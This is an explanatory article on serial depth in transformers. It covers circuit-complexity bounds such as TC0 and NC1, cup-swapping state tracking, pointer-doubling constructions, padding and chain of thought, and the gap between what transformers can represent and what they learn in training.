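# Serial depth and whether transformers learn the iterative algorithms they can represent

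## What is serial depth, and how does representing an algorithm differ from learning it?

A transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies nearly all large language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers in sequence. Each layer can build only on what the earlier layers computed. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computations in which each needs the result of the one before. The number of layers limits that chain, and therefore which step-by-step procedures a transformer can carry out before it produces each piece of output. Theorists have worked out a good deal about which procedures fit within this limit. But a transformer that can represent a procedure may not learn it in training, and trained transformers have often done worse in experiments than the theory alone would suggest.

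### Inside a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the input step as turning each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, by adding a vector for the token's identity to a vector for its place in the sequence. Each layer then turns this sequence of vectors, one per position, into a new sequence of the same length.

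A layer has an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from the current vector at each position $i$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{key}}$, where $d_{key}$ is the length of the keys. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and position $i$ receives the weighted average of the values. A layer usually runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward sublayer then multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Each sublayer adds its result to the existing vector, so information from early layers can survive into later ones.

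Width, loosely, is the size of these vectors, which roughly determines how much one position can hold. Precision is the number of bits in each number, typically 16 or 32. Theorists usually let precision grow with the logarithm of the input length. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) explains that with a constant number of bits, a head that spreads its attention evenly over a long enough text would have weights so small that they all round to zero.

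A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. In a language model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the vector at the last position determines the next token.

A transformer computes layer 7 at position 100 from the layer-6 vectors at positions 1 to 100, without using anything from layer 7 itself. It can therefore compute layer 7 at every position at the same time, however long the text is, but only after layer 6 has finished. A recurrent neural network, an older design, takes in one token at a time and updates a running state, so its chain of computation gets longer with every token. Transformers lack this growing chain, but they train faster. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any architecture as easy to parallelize as the transformer will have similar limits on what it can compute.

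### Twelve swaps

The shell game makes a good running example, and researchers use it themselves. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, a 2026 paper of that title, trains models on five identical cups and up to 16 swaps of neighbouring cups. Take five positions in a row, put a ball under the cup at position 1, and make these twelve swaps:

1–2, 2–3, 4–5, 3–4, 1–2, 4–5, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 1–2, 3–4, 2–3

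The obvious method is to follow the ball. After each swap, it is at position 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and finally 2. Each position depends on the one before it, so the method has a serial depth of twelve. The order of the swaps also matters. If the second swap came before the first, the ball would be at position 2 after both, instead of position 3.

State tracking means working out the current state of a system after a sequence of updates. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) find the same structure in chess moves, code that reassigns variables, and stories where people trade coins.

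Twelve is the depth of one method, but a shallower one exists. We can combine the first two swaps without knowing where the ball is. Together they move the cup at position 1 to position 3, the cup at 2 to 1 and the cup at 3 to 2, and they leave the other two in place. We can record this in a table with five entries. At the same time, five other people can make tables for the remaining five pairs of swaps. A second round merges the six tables into three, a third leaves two, and a fourth leaves one, which maps position 1 to position 2. This method needs four rounds instead of twelve, though each round takes more work. A thousand swaps would need ten rounds. No known method handles any number of swaps in a fixed number of rounds with a reasonable amount of hardware, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

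By contrast, finding what share of the same twelve swaps moved the cup in the middle only takes counting. The answer is six of twelve, or half. Each swap can be checked alone and in any order, so the task needs little serial depth however many swaps there are. If swaps that moved the middle cup are marked 1 and the rest 0, an attention head can average the marks over all the positions in a single layer, whether there are twelve swaps or twelve thousand.

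Adding layers lengthens the chain that a model can compute in one forward pass. It does so for every input, and the designer must choose the number of layers before training. OLMo 7B has 32 layers, and LLaMA 3.1 70B has 80.

Another option is to reuse layers, as in a looped transformer, which sends the vectors through the same block several times and so adds no weights. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a model with $s$ initial layers, $r$ repeated layers and $t$ final layers. Its depth after $k$ repetitions is $s + rk + t$, and $k$ can grow with the input.

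The remaining option is chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back before it answers. Each token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, but only as much of it as fits into a token. The number of serial steps can therefore grow with the length of the text.

### Circuits and parallel time

Layers are a convenient unit of depth, but it isn't clear what should count as a layer or whether all layers should count equally. For example, a normalization step might count as its own layer, and an attention layer might count for more than a single matrix multiplication. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by measuring circuit depth instead. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple operations called gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its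 depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. With one processor for every gate, the running time is proportional to the depth, so depth measures parallel time and size measures total work.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, a gate combines at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two levels. A toy network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units has a calculated depth of nine. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, they calculate a depth of at most $4370 + 8 \log_2 T$ on a text of $T$ tokens, or 4,490 at the longest input the model accepts. The figure for the 27B version is 11,662. These are upper bounds, since a shallower circuit for the same function may exist. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) built a related measure and found that it correlates strongly with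 the number of layers across open-weight models, with some exceptions, so layer counts remain a fair shorthand for comparing models.

Complexity theory measures depth more coarsely, by how it must grow as the input grows. It groups problems into classes by the resources that suffice to solve them. The table lists six classes, each containing the ones above it. The three circuit classes use one circuit for each input length, and the circuit's size may grow only polynomially with that length.

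| Class | Resources allowed | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to an AND or OR | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote | Deciding whether more than half of the bits are 1 |
| NC1 | Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length; gates with at most two inputs | Finding where five cups end up after any number of swaps |
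| L | A sequential machine whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input length | Deciding whether a path joins two nodes of a graph |
| NL | The same memory, but the machine may guess | The same question when the edges are one-way |
| P | Time polynomial in the input length | Solving a system of linear equations |

A single simple program must also be able to generate the circuit for every input length. Without this condition, called uniformity, the circuit for each length could have built-in answers to a problem that no program can solve.

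*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) notes that specialists often regard TC0 as the class of efficiently parallelizable problems. Under the usual assumption about precision, fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC0, which is why much of the theory depends on the distinction between TC0 and NC1. The cup problem with five cups is complete for NC1, meaning that every problem in NC1 can be translated into it with little computation, so it lies outside TC0 if the two classes differ. With three cups, the problem is in TC0.

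Mathematicians have proved that no AC0 circuit family computes majority, so AC0 is smaller than TC0. They have no such proof for the later pairs of neighbouring classes, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 equals P is open. The claim that a fixed-depth transformer cannot track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps therefore rests on a widely held conjecture. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, and a modest number of layers is enough to track twelve swaps.

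### Four claims about one algorithm

"Transformers can track state" might mean that some setting of the weights tracks state, that training reaches such a setting, that the trained model still tracks state on inputs unlike its training data, or that it does so by the steps its designers had in mind. Researchers easily confuse these four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A transformer can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes that function. This can be settled mathematically, either by writing down the weights or by proving that none would work. A failed training run is no evidence against representability, since the right weights may exist even if training didn't find them. The answer can depend on what kind of attention is assumed. For example, Strobl and colleagues list a proof that transformers cannot compute parity (whether a string contains an odd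 number of 1s) if each head attends to exactly one position, as well as an explicit construction that computes it with softmax attention.

The basic evidence on whether a transformer learns an algorithm comes from training it from several random starting points, with varying amounts of data, and testing it on fresh examples from the same distribution as the training set. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) did this for 19 task settings with a four-layer transformer, using inputs of size 8 to 256 and up to 65,536 training examples. They counted a task as solved at a given size if any of five runs scored at least 90% on a scale where guessing scores zero. The model learned majority at every size. On parity, it failed to fit even its training data. With inputs of size 8 and the largest training set, its training accuracy ranged from 49.7% to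 59.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so a lookup table would have been more accurate. Training accuracy is worth reporting alongside test accuracy because a model that can't fit its training data isn't failing for lack of examples.

Altabaa and colleagues found a similar gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn, using tasks that chain several lookups. Small transformers can represent a fixed number of hops, where a hop is one step from a fact to the next. The model learned the task with one hop, succeeded with two only at the smallest input size, and never succeeded with three.

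A negative result of this kind can reflect the training setup as much as the architecture. The same transformers failed to learn whether a given edge exists in a graph when they got feedback only on the final answer, but they could learn the task with feedback on every edge. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports that transformers needed feedback on the state throughout the sequence to learn permutation tracking. The training data also matter. Five pretrained language models, with their reasoning switched off, did badly on the majority task as the inputs grew, although small transformers trained only on that task had learned it.

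Proofs about learning are rarer than proofs about representation. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that parity is unlearnable for long enough inputs, within a framework that starts from randomly initialized transformers. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) instead starts from hand-built transformers and derives bounds on the number of examples that training needs.

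A model can score perfectly on new examples and still have learned something that works only for inputs of the familiar size. Researchers check for this by testing the model outside its training distribution, most often on longer inputs, which is called length generalization. Altabaa and colleagues trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. Models passed this test on the majority task but failed it on matching brackets nested at most four deep, although the four-layer model had learned that bracket task at every size when trained on that size. The result was the reverse for a single type of bracket with no limit on nesting. The standard model handled inputs only up to size 64, yet one run of one of the 27 combinations stayed correct up to size 256. Training can therefore reach such a solution, but there is little reason to expect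 it from any particular run.

Accuracy cannot show whether a model computes its answers by the intended steps, even on long inputs, because different procedures can give the same answers. The evidence has to come from inside the model. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the arrangement of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements, and worked out beforehand what each candidate procedure would look like inside the model. If the model followed the objects one update at a time, each additional layer would compute one more state. If it merged neighbouring updates, as in the four-round method for the cups, the number of updates combined would double with each layer.

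They used two main tools, probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the current arrangement, from the model's internal vectors. It shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. Activation patching tests whether the model does. The experimenter changes the first update in the input, runs the model again, pastes in vectors from the original run at chosen places, and checks whether the original answer comes back.

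Li and colleagues found no sign that their models tracked the swaps step by step. Some models merged updates in the doubling pattern. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which for five objects rules out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements, and then found the rest by merging. Parity alone would be a heuristic, but these models combined it with a real procedure, though somewhat unreliably. Which mechanism a model learned varied from run to run and sometimes made a large difference on long sequences. Even a correct procedure can fail on longer inputs. If the stretch covered doubles with each layer, four layers can handle sixteen swaps but not seventeen.

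## What can a transformer of fixed depth not compute?

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can compute only functions in TC0, by showing that a constant-depth circuit can simulate the forward pass.

### From layers to circuits

Suppose the input has $n$ tokens and each vector in the model takes up at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, for some constant $c$. Such a vector has at most $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible values, so any function of it fits into a lookup table with $n^c$ rows. A circuit can implement the table with one AND gate per row, which checks whether the vector matches that row, and OR gates that combine the results. This takes two or three levels of gates for any function. The table's size is polynomial in $n$, but with $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 3$ it already has a billion rows.

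Most of the transformer reduces to such tables:

- The embedding of a token depends only on its identity and position, so a table can supply it.
- An attention score depends on two vectors. One table for each pair of positions, all working side by side, produces every score.
- The softmax and the weighted average both need sums over up to $n$ positions. No table of polynomial size can take in $n$ vectors at once, but threshold gates can add $n$ short numbers in constant depth. This is why the bound is TC0 and not something smaller.
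- The feed-forward sublayer works on one position at a time, so a table is enough again.

If each layer needs $k$ levels of gates, a transformer with $L$ layers has a circuit depth of about $kL$. This depth is constant, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

The limit on precision keeps the tables small. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode the entire input. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program relied on unlimited precision and also let the model write intermediate tokens. Logarithmic precision is still enough for one position to store a pointer to any other.

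Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that each component needs little working memory to compute. One program with logarithmic memory can then write out the circuit for every input length, which makes the circuit family uniform. Without uniformity, TC0 would contain a version of the halting problem: given an input of length n, decide whether program number n ever halts. TC0 would then not fit inside L or P, and we could infer little about ordinary algorithms from membership in it.

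In real models, the precision stays the same however long the text gets. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter bound for this case: with a constant number of bits and rounding after every addition, a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in AC0. Such a model can't count very far. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a running total of ones stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. In the usual 32-bit format, it stops at 16,777,216. Rounding also can't make the total cycle between values to track odd and even, because a larger total before an addition never leads to a smaller total after it, and repeating an update with this property eventually leaves the total unchanged. Majority and parity are provably outside AC0, so the bound rules out both at large enough lengths without relying on any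 conjecture.

### How five cups compute a logical formula

David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC1. His proof converts a logical formula into such a series.

We can use two shuffles of the five cups to compute "$x$ and $y$" for two statements $x$ and $y$. Shuffle A moves the cup at position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Shuffle B moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. If we do A, then B, then undo A, then undo B, the cup from position 1 ends up at position 3, and no cup is back where it started. If we leave out A and its undoing, B and its undoing cancel, and every cup returns to its place. The same happens if we leave out B and its undoing. So if we do and undo A only when $x$ is true, and B only when $y$ is true, a ball that starts at position 1 ends up at position 3 exactly when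 both are true.

The four-part sequence again moves the five cups around in a single cycle, so it can serve as A or B in a larger sequence once the positions are relabelled. An extra fixed shuffle implements "not", and "and" and "not" are enough to build any formula. Each level of the formula makes the sequence at most about four times as long, so a formula with $\log_2 n$ levels becomes a game of roughly $4^{\log_2 n} = n^2$ shuffles. Every problem in NC1 has formulas of logarithmic depth, so each becomes a cup game of polynomial length.

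With three cups, the nesting fails. Doing two shuffles and undoing them in this way can only rotate the three cups or leave them alone, and two rotations give the same result in either order, so everything cancels at the next level. With four cups, the nesting lasts one level longer. Five is the smallest number of cups for which it can go on forever. Algebraists call a system soluble if the nesting always reaches a level where everything cancels.

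A fixed-depth transformer cannot track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps unless TC0 equals NC1. With constant precision, this limit holds without any conjecture, because the five-object problem is provably outside AC0, as Li, Liu and colleagues note.

Most state tracking in practice is easier than this. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking into four levels by what a program may do to its variables. The results depend on the kind of attention. Theorists often use averaging hard attention, an idealization in which a position attends equally to all positions that tie for the highest score.

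| What an update may do | Example | Fixed-depth transformers that can represent every such task |
|---|---|---|
| Set a variable once | let x = 4 | Softmax attention with constant precision |
| Overwrite a variable with a given value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Averaging hard attention with logarithmic precision |
| Change a variable according to its own value, within a finite range | x = x + 5 | Averaging hard attention with logarithmic precision |
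| Copy or swap variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | None, if TC0 differs from NC1 |

The third level consists of the soluble systems, which under the same conjecture are exactly the finite-state tasks in TC0. Nobody knows whether softmax attention with logarithmic precision can represent all of them.

### Paths in graphs

Graph connectivity is higher in the table of complexity classes than the cup game. A machine with a logarithmic amount of working memory has only polynomially many possible memory states. If we draw a node for each state and a one-way edge for each step the machine may take, the machine can answer "yes" exactly when a path leads from its starting state to an accepting one. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses this construction to explain why finding paths along one-way edges is complete for NL, the class of problems such a machine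 can solve if it is allowed to guess. When edges run both ways, the problem is complete for L.

If a fixed-depth transformer solved connectivity for graphs of every size, TC0 would equal L, or NL if the edges are one-way. L and NL both contain NC1, so if TC0 differs from NC1, it must also differ from L and NL. But even if TC0 equals NC1, connectivity might still be out of reach. The connectivity result therefore rests on a weaker assumption than the result about cups.

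A second argument about connectivity is based on limits to communication rather than computation. According to Altabaa and colleagues, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky treat a transformer's positions as separate machines with unlimited computing power that can exchange only a bounded amount of data per layer. Researchers conjecture that in this setting, even telling one large cycle from two cycles of half the size takes a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the graph's size. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) recounts that logarithmic depth is also sufficient for connectivity.

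### Padding adds room but no steps

A simple way to give a model more computation is to append meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, before it answers. Researchers call these padding tokens, or pause tokens when they train the model with a special symbol. Each one adds another vector at every layer, so the model has more places to store and combine intermediate results. But the longest chain of computations still passes through the same number of layers. The extra tokens are the same whatever the model computes, so they carry no information from the last layer back to the first.

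The TC0 bound still holds with padding because polynomially many extra tokens lengthen an input from $n$ to at most $n^k$ tokens for some constant $k$. Since $\log n^k = k \log n$, all the tables remain polynomial in size.

The bound leaves open whether transformers can solve everything in TC0 or only a small part of it, and padding matters to the answer. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision and polynomial padding solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0. The proof uses the fact that every such problem can be written as a logical formula with phrases like "for every position" and "for most positions". On an input of length $n$, there are $n^k$ ways to assign positions to a formula's $k$ variables. Each padding token represents one assignment, and attention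 evaluates each phrase by averaging over the tokens whose assignments differ only in that phrase's variable.

London and Kanade studied transformers whose vectors grow only logarithmically with input length in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025). They proved that, with constant precision, these models can compute only part of AC0 without pause tokens, but all of it with them. They also found that two-layer transformers could learn parity with pause tokens and seemed unable to without them. So a lack of space for parallel computation can be the bottleneck, at least for a task as parallel as parity. Pause tokens would not solve the five-cups problem at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. Chain of thought, unlike pause tokens, adds serial steps. Li, Liu and colleagues proved that $T$ written tokens are enough to carry out a circuit with $T$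 gates.

### Limits that need no conjecture

Theorists have proved several limits outright, though mostly for restricted models, for a fixed number of layers or for very hard problems.

The oldest result is from 2020, when Michael Hahn proved that fixed-depth transformers cannot recognize parity or certain nested brackets, as *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) recounts. The full impossibility applies to hard attention, where each head picks out one position. Hahn's result for softmax attention is weaker. Changing one token in a text of length $n$ moves the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but flipping a single bit always reverses the parity. A softmax transformer can still compute parity correctly, as the known explicit construction does, but its margin between "odd" and "even" tends to vanish as the text gets longer. This shrinking margin is a plausible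 reason that parity is hard to learn, and it is unrelated to serial depth.

Chen, Peng and Wu studied how depth affects function composition in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024). The input lists several functions as tables, and the model must apply them in sequence, looking up each output in the next table. They proved that to compose $L$ functions, a language-model-style transformer with $L$ layers needs vectors whose size grows as a power of the input length, while one with $L + 1$ layers can use exponentially smaller vectors. The proof needs no conjecture because it counts the bits that can pass between positions, and such arguments are much easier to complete than arguments about circuits. However, the bound weakens quickly with depth, so it excludes very little for a model with dozens of layers at realistic sizes.

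In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved that deeper transformers can recognize more languages than shallower ones, using strings made of alternating blocks of two letters. Their models have constant precision everywhere except inside the sums that attention computes. These models are equivalent in power to C-RASP, a small programming language whose only way to move information between positions is to count how many earlier positions satisfy some condition. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses later work on C-RASP to show that such transformers can't even handle every task on the second level of the table, where a program only overwrites variables with given values. This limit also doesn't depend on any conjecture. It is quite severe, because researchers often use C-RASP to predict on which tasks transformers will generalize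 to longer inputs.

The TC0 bound also has some unconditional consequences. Merrill and Sabharwal list planning, which means deciding whether some sequence of actions with preconditions and effects can reach a goal, among the problems that transformers cannot solve perfectly. Planning is complete for the class of problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory, and a classical theorem shows that this class is larger than L, which contains uniform TC0. Transformers also cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that TC0 circuits cannot compute it under a strict form of uniformity, and Altabaa and colleagues note that the most recent proofs place transformers in TC0 under that same form.

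For five cups and for connectivity, no such proof exists.

### The conjectures in December 2026

Whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to remain open. *TC0 wires*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, listed the question as open on 10 August 2026, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from November, has to assume that the classes differ.

The best lower bounds known for threshold circuits are weak. A threshold circuit of depth $d$ that computes the parity of $n$ bits needs at least $n^{1 + c^{-d}}$ wires, with $c \approx 2.41$. For 1,000 bits, leaving out constant factors, this gives about 1,640 wires at depth 3 and 1,001 at depth 10, which is barely more than one wire per bit. But Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of the same form would separate TC0 from NC1 if it held for an NC1-complete problem and for every $c$ above 1. *TC0 wires* describes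 the constant 2.41 as the only obstacle. The separation is probably further off than this suggests, because TC0 circuits can apparently produce outputs that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, and this prevents a family of standard techniques called natural proofs from yielding strong bounds against them.

AI systems have settled many questions in complexity theory since August. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems (Fortnow, *Open No More*, 2026). The list of results in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes no title on L versus NL or on TC0 versus NC1. One manuscript proves that L = RL = BPL, where RL and BPL are the two randomized versions of L (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026). This means that a machine with logarithmic memory gains nothing from flipping coins. It doesn't settle L versus NL, because NL lets a machine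 guess, which is a different and possibly much greater power.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that both proofs end in diagonalization, an old technique that should avoid the natural-proofs obstacle. This is encouraging because the same obstacle makes it hard to prove what TC0 can't compute. But the result concerns circuits that only add and multiply, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that it doesn't imply even the corresponding statement about ordinary logic circuits.

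P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that P and NP differ would show that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. It would not settle whether they can solve the cup problem, because TC0 could still equal NC1.

If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the upper bound on transformers would still hold, but it would no longer rule out tracking five cups. The padding theorem would then imply that some fixed-depth transformer can track them at every length, although it might need an impractically large number of padding tokens.

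### Bounds that lost their support

Some other results about attention do rest on an assumption that was refuted this autumn. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, takes exponential time to solve. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported OpenAI's proof that the hypothesis is false, and Aaronson credits Anthropic with a refutation as well. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) implies the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it is false too.

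In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), Alman and Song gave an algorithm that approximates attention in nearly linear time when the numbers in the queries and keys are small, and argued from SETH that larger numbers force nearly quadratic time. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), Alman and Yu argued from similar assumptions that no architecture with a running time well below quadratic can find the most similar pair in a collection of documents, a task that transformers can represent. The deductions from SETH are still valid, but their premise is false. The failure of SETH doesn't by itself give a faster algorithm for either task, so the conclusions may still be true.

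None of this affects the TC0 results. Alman, Song and Yu asked how much total work a computation takes, such as whether $n^2$ steps could be reduced to $n^{1.9}$. The TC0 bound concerns depth and allows any polynomial amount of work. The translation from transformers to circuits depends on no assumption about 3-SAT, and neither does the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. At most, the refutation is a reason to be somewhat less confident in widely held conjectures. Aaronson's confidence that P differs from NP fell from 97% to 95% after it, then rose to 96% with the proof about VP and VNP.

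### Inputs of ordinary length

All the circuit bounds concern inputs that grow without limit, but language models have a maximum input length. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may easily solve even the hard problems on their list when the input is small. For any single input length, one huge lookup table would solve them.

In the cup game, repeatedly merging neighbouring swaps in pairs takes 20 rounds for a million swaps, and OLMo 7B has 32 layers. If a layer or so is enough per round, a model of ordinary depth could represent a correct procedure for about as many swaps as fit into its input. NC1-hardness therefore can't explain why a language model gets the ball's position wrong after fifty swaps.

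The theory might still be a useful guide to which tasks transformers will struggle with. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of this kind with the behaviour of trained transformers and found that the theories were much more accurate when they classified a task as hard than when they classified it as easy. But a theory can correctly predict a failure and be wrong about its cause. Several of the theories classify parity as hard because transformers supposedly can't represent it, but trained transformers fail to fit even the training data, which suggests a problem with optimization instead. The theories that assume hard attention also wrongly classify majority as hard.

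In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, transformers trained directly on the benchmark's tasks failed to generalize to longer sequences, even on the easiest level, where a program sets each variable once. Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easiest levels but got much worse as length increased on the third, where a variable changes according to its own value. The TC0 bound does not rule out any task on that level, so a shortage of layers is not the obvious explanation for the drop. Training might account for some of it, and so might limited precision, since the benchmark runs to 64,000 updates.

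## How much does each added layer buy?

Tracking five cups as they are swapped, or finding paths in a graph, appears to need more layers as the input grows. The obvious methods take one step for every swap or edge, but the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Adding a fixed number of layers therefore doubles the length a transformer can handle.

### Sixteen pointers in four layers

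Suppose 17 nodes, A to Q, form a chain in which A points to B, B points to C, and so on up to Q, which points to itself. The input lists each node with its pointer, in scrambled order, and the task is to find the node 16 steps after A. Following the pointers one by one takes 16 lookups, each of which depends on the one before.

A transformer can make lookups from every node at once. In each layer, the position for a node uses its current pointer as a query to find the node it names, then copies that node's pointer. In the first layer, A looks up B and copies B's pointer, C, while C looks up D and copies D's pointer, E. In the second layer, A looks up C and gets E, which is four steps ahead of A.

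| | Pointer at A | Pointer at C | Pointer at E | Pointer at I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | B | D | F | J |
| After layer 1 | C | E | G | K |
| After layer 2 | E | G | I | M |
| After layer 3 | I | K | M | Q |
| After layer 4 | Q | Q | Q | Q |

Each layer doubles the distance, so four layers replace 16 steps. But the transformer does more work. The 17 nodes make 68 lookups over four layers, and most of these don't affect the answer.

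### Combining updates in pairs

The same trick works for state tracking, with a table for each update instead of a pointer. Repeatedly merging neighbouring swaps in pairs gives only the final arrangement of the cups, but a variant gives the arrangement after every swap. Each token starts with the table for its own swap. In layer $l$, it combines its table with the one held $2^{l-1}$ tokens earlier. Li and colleagues write this rule as $h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\,h_{t,\,l-1}$, where $h_{t,l}$ is the table at token $t$ after layer $l$.

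In the game with twelve swaps, the table at the last token covers swaps 11 and 12 after one layer, swaps 9 to 12 after two, and swaps 5 to 12 after three. The fourth layer fetches the table at token 4, which covers the first four swaps. That table takes the ball from position 1 to 4, and the table for the last eight swaps takes it from 4 to 2, the right answer.

This works because we can group the updates in any way that keeps their order, and because a combined table always has five entries, the same as the table for a single swap. Combined tables also stay the same size for any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. They don't for a program whose memory grows with its input, because the table would need an entry for every possible content of the memory.

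### From the trick to a transformer

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a looped transformer can recognize any regular language, which is any set of strings that a finite automaton accepts. Their construction uses the same weights at every input length. For an input of length $n$, it repeats a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and then applies nine final layers.

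Much of the eight-layer block is bookkeeping. At each stage, half the remaining tokens drop out of the tournament, and the model has to count tokens to determine which ones stay in. Layers also add their results to the existing vectors, so a later layer must subtract an old table before a new one can replace it. If each layer can have its own weights, the stage number can be built into them, and $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough.

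By this formula, 32 layers are guaranteed to handle 64 tokens, and 80 layers are guaranteed to handle 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 tokens, but these figures leave out the rounding. Other constructions may need fewer layers. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs only one more layer each time $k$ doubles, for a task that alternates $k$ permutations given in the input with $k$ others stored in the weights. When $k$ is a power of two, $\log_2 k + 1$ layers solve this task exactly. However, the vectors also grow with $k$. For permutations of $N$ objects, each vector has $kN(3 + \log_2 k)$ entries, so with five objects it has 560 entries for $k = 16$ and 66,560 for $k = 1{,}024$.

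Graph connectivity takes two layers for each doubling of the path length, because a node can have many neighbours and the path might go through any of them. Suppose the model has already marked every pair of nodes joined by a path of at most $2^l$ edges. One layer checks, for every triple $(i, k, j)$, whether such paths lead from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$. The next layer checks, for every pair $(i, j)$, whether any $k$ passed that test. Merrill and Sabharwal add 17 layers at the start and one at the end, so a model with 32 layers can handle graphs of up to 128 nodes, and one with 80 layers up to 2.1 billion.

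The second figure is a misleading guide to practice. The construction needs a separate padding token for every triple of nodes, or about 2.1 million tokens for 128 nodes and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion nodes. For large graphs, the number of tokens becomes impractical long before the number of layers does.

### More layers, more width or more written tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal also compared extra depth with two other ways to add computation, one of which is extra width. A transformer with fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. So if TC0 differs from NC1, polynomial width cannot replace the extra layers.

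A chain of thought with only logarithmically many tokens doesn't get past TC0 either, because there are too few possible chains. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $n^{c \log_2 V}$ chains of $c \log_2 n$ tokens, which is a polynomial number. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Chain of thought therefore has to grow faster than logarithmically to help with these problems, whereas depth does not.

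This comparison counts serial steps, not total work. Another pass through a repeated block updates every position, while generating another token adds only one position. With longer chains of thought, transformers can also solve problems that transformers of logarithmic depth probably can't solve without them.

### The depth that training needed

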